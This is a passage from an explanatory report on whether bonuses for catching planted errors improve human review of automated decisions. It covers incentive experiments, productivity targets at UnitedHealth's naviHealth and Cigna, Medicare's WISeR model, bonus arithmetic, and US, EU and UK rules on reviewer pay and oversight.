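| Holstein and colleagues | Distorted images | About 50% | 3p or 6p per image for solving it correctly | Much less acceptance, accuracy little changed |
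| Jain and colleagues | Facts in AI-written sentences | About 40% of the sentences compared | An hour's wage for 80% accuracy | No overall gain |
| Beck and colleagues | Emissions figures | 57% of the items scored | 75p for the top 10% | No meaningful effect |

The studies disagree partly because the researchers paid for different things. Holstein and colleagues attached money to choosing a button, while Jain and colleagues and Beck and colleagues paid for being right. People can choose a different button at will but can't make themselves more accurate that way, so it isn't surprising that pay had a much bigger effect on the choice than on accuracy.

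The size of the bonus probably matters less than whether more effort leads to a better answer. Anyone who patiently traces a maze will find the exit and can earn the money, but a person may stare at a badly distorted photograph and never recognise the animal. Jain and colleagues got people to slow down by offering to double an hour's pay, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in online workers, who found more typos for a bonus but didn't get better at transcribing heavy accents.

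In Beck and colleagues' study, total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for people's characteristics and attitudes, the researchers found that those who took longer caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Neither result shows what would happen if a bonus made the same people slow down.

The size of the bonus still matters when people could do better by trying harder. An average prize of 7.5p is too small to test whether more careful reading would have caught the figures from the wrong year. Neither null result rules out the possibility that a reviewer at the benefits office who missed similar errors would catch more of them if paid $10 for each one.

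All four experiments are a poor guide to ordinary reviewing because the AI was wrong so often, between a fifth and three-fifths of the time. That gave people good reason to check it without a bonus, which left less for a bonus to add. At the benefits office only 2% of decisions are wrong, and Paul has stopped checking. A bonus could affect him more than an online worker who was already trying, or it could affect him less, because he would have to read about 50 claims to find each natural error. None of the experiments tested whether people keep that up for money.

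### No field trial

None of these papers reports a field trial that paid workplace reviewers for catching planted errors in automated decisions. Every experiment here recruited people through Prolific for sessions of a few minutes to a few hours. The experiment with Indian loan officers involved professionals but no automated decisions.

The result could differ at work, where a salaried reviewer has a career to think about, colleagues to compare notes with and a manager who may dislike overrides, and sees the same kinds of claim for months. Holstein and colleagues point out that a bonus might lose its effect as people get used to it, or people might find better ways to exploit it. Within five minutes, their participants found a way to collect money by repeating the AI's answer.

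A first trial could give one group of reviewers no bonus, a second a bonus for catching errors in any claim, and a third a bonus only for catching errors in claims where the software's confidence was low. All three groups would get the same planted errors. The office would have to compare how many natural errors each group caught, how many false alarms it raised and how many claims it finished. If the office counted only how often reviewers disagreed with the software, it could mistake more frequent disagreement for better checking.

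## What reviewers are paid for in practice and what the law allows

Many reviewers already have targets for speed, volume or agreement with the software, and a bonus for catching errors would have to compete with them. The best-documented cases come from American health insurers, where a reviewer's decision can end payment for a patient's care.

### Staying close to the prediction

naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages care after hospital stays for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long they will need to stay in a nursing home. A case manager gathers the records, runs the software, and either asks for more days or recommends that the insurer stop paying. A company doctor makes the final decision.

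Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for this work. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023, the limit fell to 1%. The company added up the days for all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients predicted to stay 100 days combined could stay no more than 101 in total.

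Suppose the software is right about nine of those patients, but the tenth needs five extra days. The case manager can then meet the target only if the other nine leave a total of four days early. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon returned to hospital, so a patient who got worse could make the target easier to meet in the same way. Paul, who accepts every automated decision, would do well under such a rule.

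Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when an employee missed it. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence on how strictly supervisors enforced it comes mainly from three former employees.

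Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that federal law blocked most of their claims, but the judge let two contract claims continue, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The company says its medical directors make coverage decisions. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers allege that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the software's recommendations. According to a Senate report they cite, the insurer's denial rate for care after hospital stays rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The targets that STAT documented date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't explain the whole increase.

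In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge in this case told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on evaluation, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. The order covers care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. It doesn't settle whether the software made the decisions. The case was still in its pre-trial stages on 1 September 2026, when the same judge's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts.

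### Minutes per case

At Cigna, another large insurer, doctors were under pressure to work quickly. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, examined spreadsheets from early 2022 that tracked more than 70 of the company's doctors, who reviewed requests that nurses had marked for refusal or were unsure about. The spreadsheets listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and two to five minutes for most drug requests.

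The reporters worked out a formula that exactly reproduced 87% of the doctors' scores. It multiplied the number of cases by the time listed for each, then divided by the hours worked. A doctor who spent eight minutes on every case listed at four minutes would score 50%. In October 2020 Cigna told one doctor, Debby Day, to reach at least 70% or risk dismissal. To do that on four-minute cases, she could spend an average of no more than 5.7 minutes on each.

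Day said she needed the time because the files contained mistakes. In one file, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound, when the patient had injured a hip. In another, the nurse had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn baby's. Day repeatedly asked how Cigna measured the quality of decisions and got no answer that satisfied her.

Day's manager at Cigna wrote in 2019 that the number of cases a doctor completed was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna told the reporters that it did not tie doctors' pay to denials or to how long they spent on cases. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. It also said that speed did not encourage refusals, because approving everything would be quicker. Day and another former Cigna doctor disagreed, because the nurses had already written the wording for a refusal.

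A separate Cigna system left even less room for checking. Its software flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. One former doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took ten seconds. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* cites ProPublica's figures of more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. Cigna said it built the system to speed up approval of claims for certain routine screenings. A lawsuit over the system is still pending, as is one against Humana over nH Predict, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

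Content moderators often have targets for both accuracy and volume. In *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019), Casey Newton described Facebook moderators who worked for a contractor in Phoenix. Each week a colleague rechecked 50 or 60 of each moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions, and the target was 95% accuracy. With 55 rechecks, a moderator who was right 95% of the time would miss the target in about half of all weeks. In response to the article, Facebook promised to audit its contractors more closely.

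### How large the bonus would have to be

Suppose the benefits office pays Marta 25 cents for each claim she finishes, on top of her wage. At 2.4 minutes a claim, she finishes 1,000 a week. If checking each claim carefully takes four minutes longer and raises the share of planted errors she catches from 60% to 90%, she finishes only 375 a week and loses $156.25 in weekly bonuses.

If the office plants 50 errors a week in her queue at either speed, careful checking earns her 15 more catches. To make up for the lost volume pay, each catch must earn at least

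b = v(N₁ − N₂) / [T(h₂ − h₁)]

v is the volume pay per claim, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of claims she finishes at the quick and careful speeds, T is the number of planted errors, and h₁ and h₂ are her detection rates. The bonus is $10.42, slightly more than the $10 in the earlier examples.

| Volume pay per claim | Weekly volume pay lost | Smallest bonus per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $31.25 | $2.08 |
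| 25 cents | $156.25 | $10.42 |
| $1 | $625 | $41.67 |

These figures depend heavily on how much the extra time helps. If Marta's detection rate rose only to 70%, she would make 5 more catches instead of 15, and the bonus would have to be $31.25 even with volume pay of 25 cents.

The number of tests matters too. If the office planted errors in 5% of claims, Marta would see 50 a week at the quick speed and catch 30. At the careful speed, she would see only about 19 and catch 17. Any bonus per catch would then reward hurrying, and a larger bonus would reward it more. To reward careful checking, the office would have to give her a fixed number of tests each week or pay her for the share she caught.

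A threat of dismissal further raises the bonus Marta needs. If working slowly adds two percentage points to her chance of losing her job each month, and losing it would cost her $20,000, her expected loss is $400 a month. Spread over about 60 extra catches, that adds about $6.67 to the bonus she needs for each one.

The office would spend less if it stopped paying for volume than if it paid for each catch. At $10.42 a catch, it would pay Marta about $469 a week for 45 catches to offset a loss of $156.25, because it would also be paying for the 30 she already makes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends removing targets that discourage scrutiny, such as those for maximum output, and rewarding good oversight.

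To get through its claims at 375 per reviewer a week, the office would need nearly 1.7 extra reviewers for every 1,000 weekly claims. If a reviewer costs $1,000 a week and the extra time helps as much with natural errors as with planted ones, the office would pay about $1,667 to catch six more natural errors, or $278 each. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs $1,000 in appeals and repayments, but an office that won't hire more reviewers can't solve the problem with a bonus.

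### Medicare's WISeR model

The US government has itself introduced a payment that grows with refusals. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, it pays technology companies to use AI to screen requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare, including nerve stimulator implants and some knee operations. Medicare began the six-year trial in six states in January 2026. A licensed clinician must decide any refusal.

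Medicare pays each company a share of the spending it averts, adjusted for quality. The quality measures cover the review process, the experience of doctors and patients, and clinical results. In simplified form,

payment = share × averted spending × quality adjustment

Suppose a company's share is 10% and a doctor requests a $20,000 implant. Refusing it earns the company $2,000, and approving it earns nothing. If poor quality scores cut the payment by a fifth, a refusal still earns $1,600. The adjustment discourages a doubtful refusal only if that one decision could noticeably lower the score.

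A separate penalty for each wrong refusal would work more directly, but it would have to be large, and Medicare would have to identify the wrong refusals. To make a company refuse only when it was at least 90% sure the refusal was right, Medicare would have to charge $18,000 for a wrong refusal that would otherwise have earned the company $2,000.

Doctors' groups and members of Congress have objected that WISeR's payment formula rewards companies for refusing care. Medicare officials answer that clinicians make the final decision and that the agency can penalise companies that refuse appropriate treatment. Medicare's recovery auditors are paid under a similar formula, but they usually challenge a payment after treatment, whereas a mistaken refusal under WISeR can delay treatment.

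The formula sets the company's income, not its clinicians' pay. A company could pay its clinicians a fixed salary and still pressure them through caseloads or promotion.

### Rules about pay and rules about oversight

A US Department of Labor regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, bars the people who run employers' disability benefit plans from basing a reviewer's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely the reviewer is to support denying benefits. A related rule covers most employer health plans. Neither governs Medicare Advantage, so they would not settle the case against UnitedHealth.

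The regulation doesn't mention speed. If refusing a claim is quicker than approving one, as the former Cigna doctors say, a bonus for speed pays more to reviewers who refuse more claims. It isn't clear that such a bonus would break the rule, because a plan could argue that it was rewarding output. The federal rule on managed care in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, is broader and bars insurers from paying reviewers in a way that gives reviewers an incentive to deny, limit or stop necessary care.

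A detection bonus could also conflict with these rules if the planted errors were mostly of one kind. Suppose a disability plan plants 40 wrong approvals and 10 wrong refusals and pays reviewers $10 for each one they catch. A reviewer who refused every claim would earn $400, while one who approved every claim would earn $100. If the plan instead paid $6.25 for each wrong approval caught and $25 for each wrong refusal, both would earn $250. The bonus would then no longer favour refusals, though the plan would still need a penalty for false alarms.

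European law concentrates on the reviewer's competence and powers. The EU's AI Act treats software that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, its makers must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding it and staying aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the software must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article includes a rule on how to pay reviewers. In July 2026, an amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions.

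In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, and the person affected then has extra rights, such as asking for a human to reconsider it. The Information Commissioner advises that reviewers should actively weigh the software's recommendation and have the authority to go against it. The Commissioner's AI audit framework also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading data to see whether they disagree with the result. This is similar to planting errors, although the framework doesn't call for a bonus.

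| Rule | Limits on reviewers' pay | Requirements for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on employers' disability plans | No reward or penalty based on the likelihood of supporting denials | Independent and impartial decisions |
| US rule on Medicaid managed care | No incentive to deny necessary care | Suitable expertise for anyone who refuses care |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No specific limit | Competence, training, authority and awareness of automation bias |
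| UK Information Commissioner's guidance | No specific limit | Active review with the authority to disagree |

Pay can still matter under the last two. An office that gave reviewers a few seconds per claim and a bonus for volume would struggle to show that they were meaningfully involved. Its pay records could be used as evidence against it, as UnitedHealth's might be in Minnesota.

### Fair treatment of reviewers

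Planted errors are also a way of monitoring employees. Mitchell and colleagues, who call them canaries, suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that employers could judge performance using data collected to support oversight. A bonus for catching planted errors does this, and it gives reviewers a reason to hide fatigue that a break could have cured.

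The office should tell reviewers how often it plants errors and what it does with the results. Under EU and UK data protection law, a reviewer's score is personal data, so employers must normally explain why they collect it and give the reviewer a copy if asked.

Reviewers also need a way to appeal. If Marta shows that a planted "error" was a defensible decision, the office should remove it from the score of everyone who saw it, because colleagues who were marked down for missing it may not have complained. An EU directive on platform work gives people who work through online platforms a right to an explanation and a human review of certain automated decisions, including refusals to pay them. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026. These rights could help data annotators whose pay depends on gold questions.

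An accurate score can still be unfair if reviewers are tested on different mixes of cases. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of planted income errors and 50% of planted medical ones. One gets 35 income errors and 15 medical ones, and scores 78% on average. The other specialises in medical claims, gets 15 income errors and 35 medical ones, and scores 62%. With a threshold of 75%, the specialist would usually miss the bonus because medical errors are harder to catch. The office could set a separate threshold for each kind of error, or give both reviewers the same mix of tests.

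Reviewers may come to depend on the money. If a reviewer regularly earns $300 a week from catches and the office introduces harder tests that cut her detection rate from 60% to 45%, she loses $75 a week even though she is just as careful as before. The office could guarantee her recent average for a few months while it works out how hard the new tests are. It should also add the bonus to the existing wage, because if it cut the wage to pay for the bonus, reviewers would lose money whenever a test was badly designed.

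US federal rules require employers to include a promised bonus for quality or accuracy in the regular rate of pay, which they use to calculate overtime for employees entitled to it. If a reviewer worked 50 hours at $20 an hour and earned a $300 bonus that week, her regular rate would be $26. Her premium for ten hours of overtime would rise from $100 to $130.

Finally, a bonus makes it easier to blame reviewers for failures they could not prevent. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who absorb the blame for failures that others helped to cause. They write about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, but a benefits reviewer can be in the same position. If the office gives Marta 2.4 minutes for a file that takes six to read, her missed errors result partly from that decision. The office should record the time and information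 she had alongside her score, and let her hold back a claim she can't check properly.
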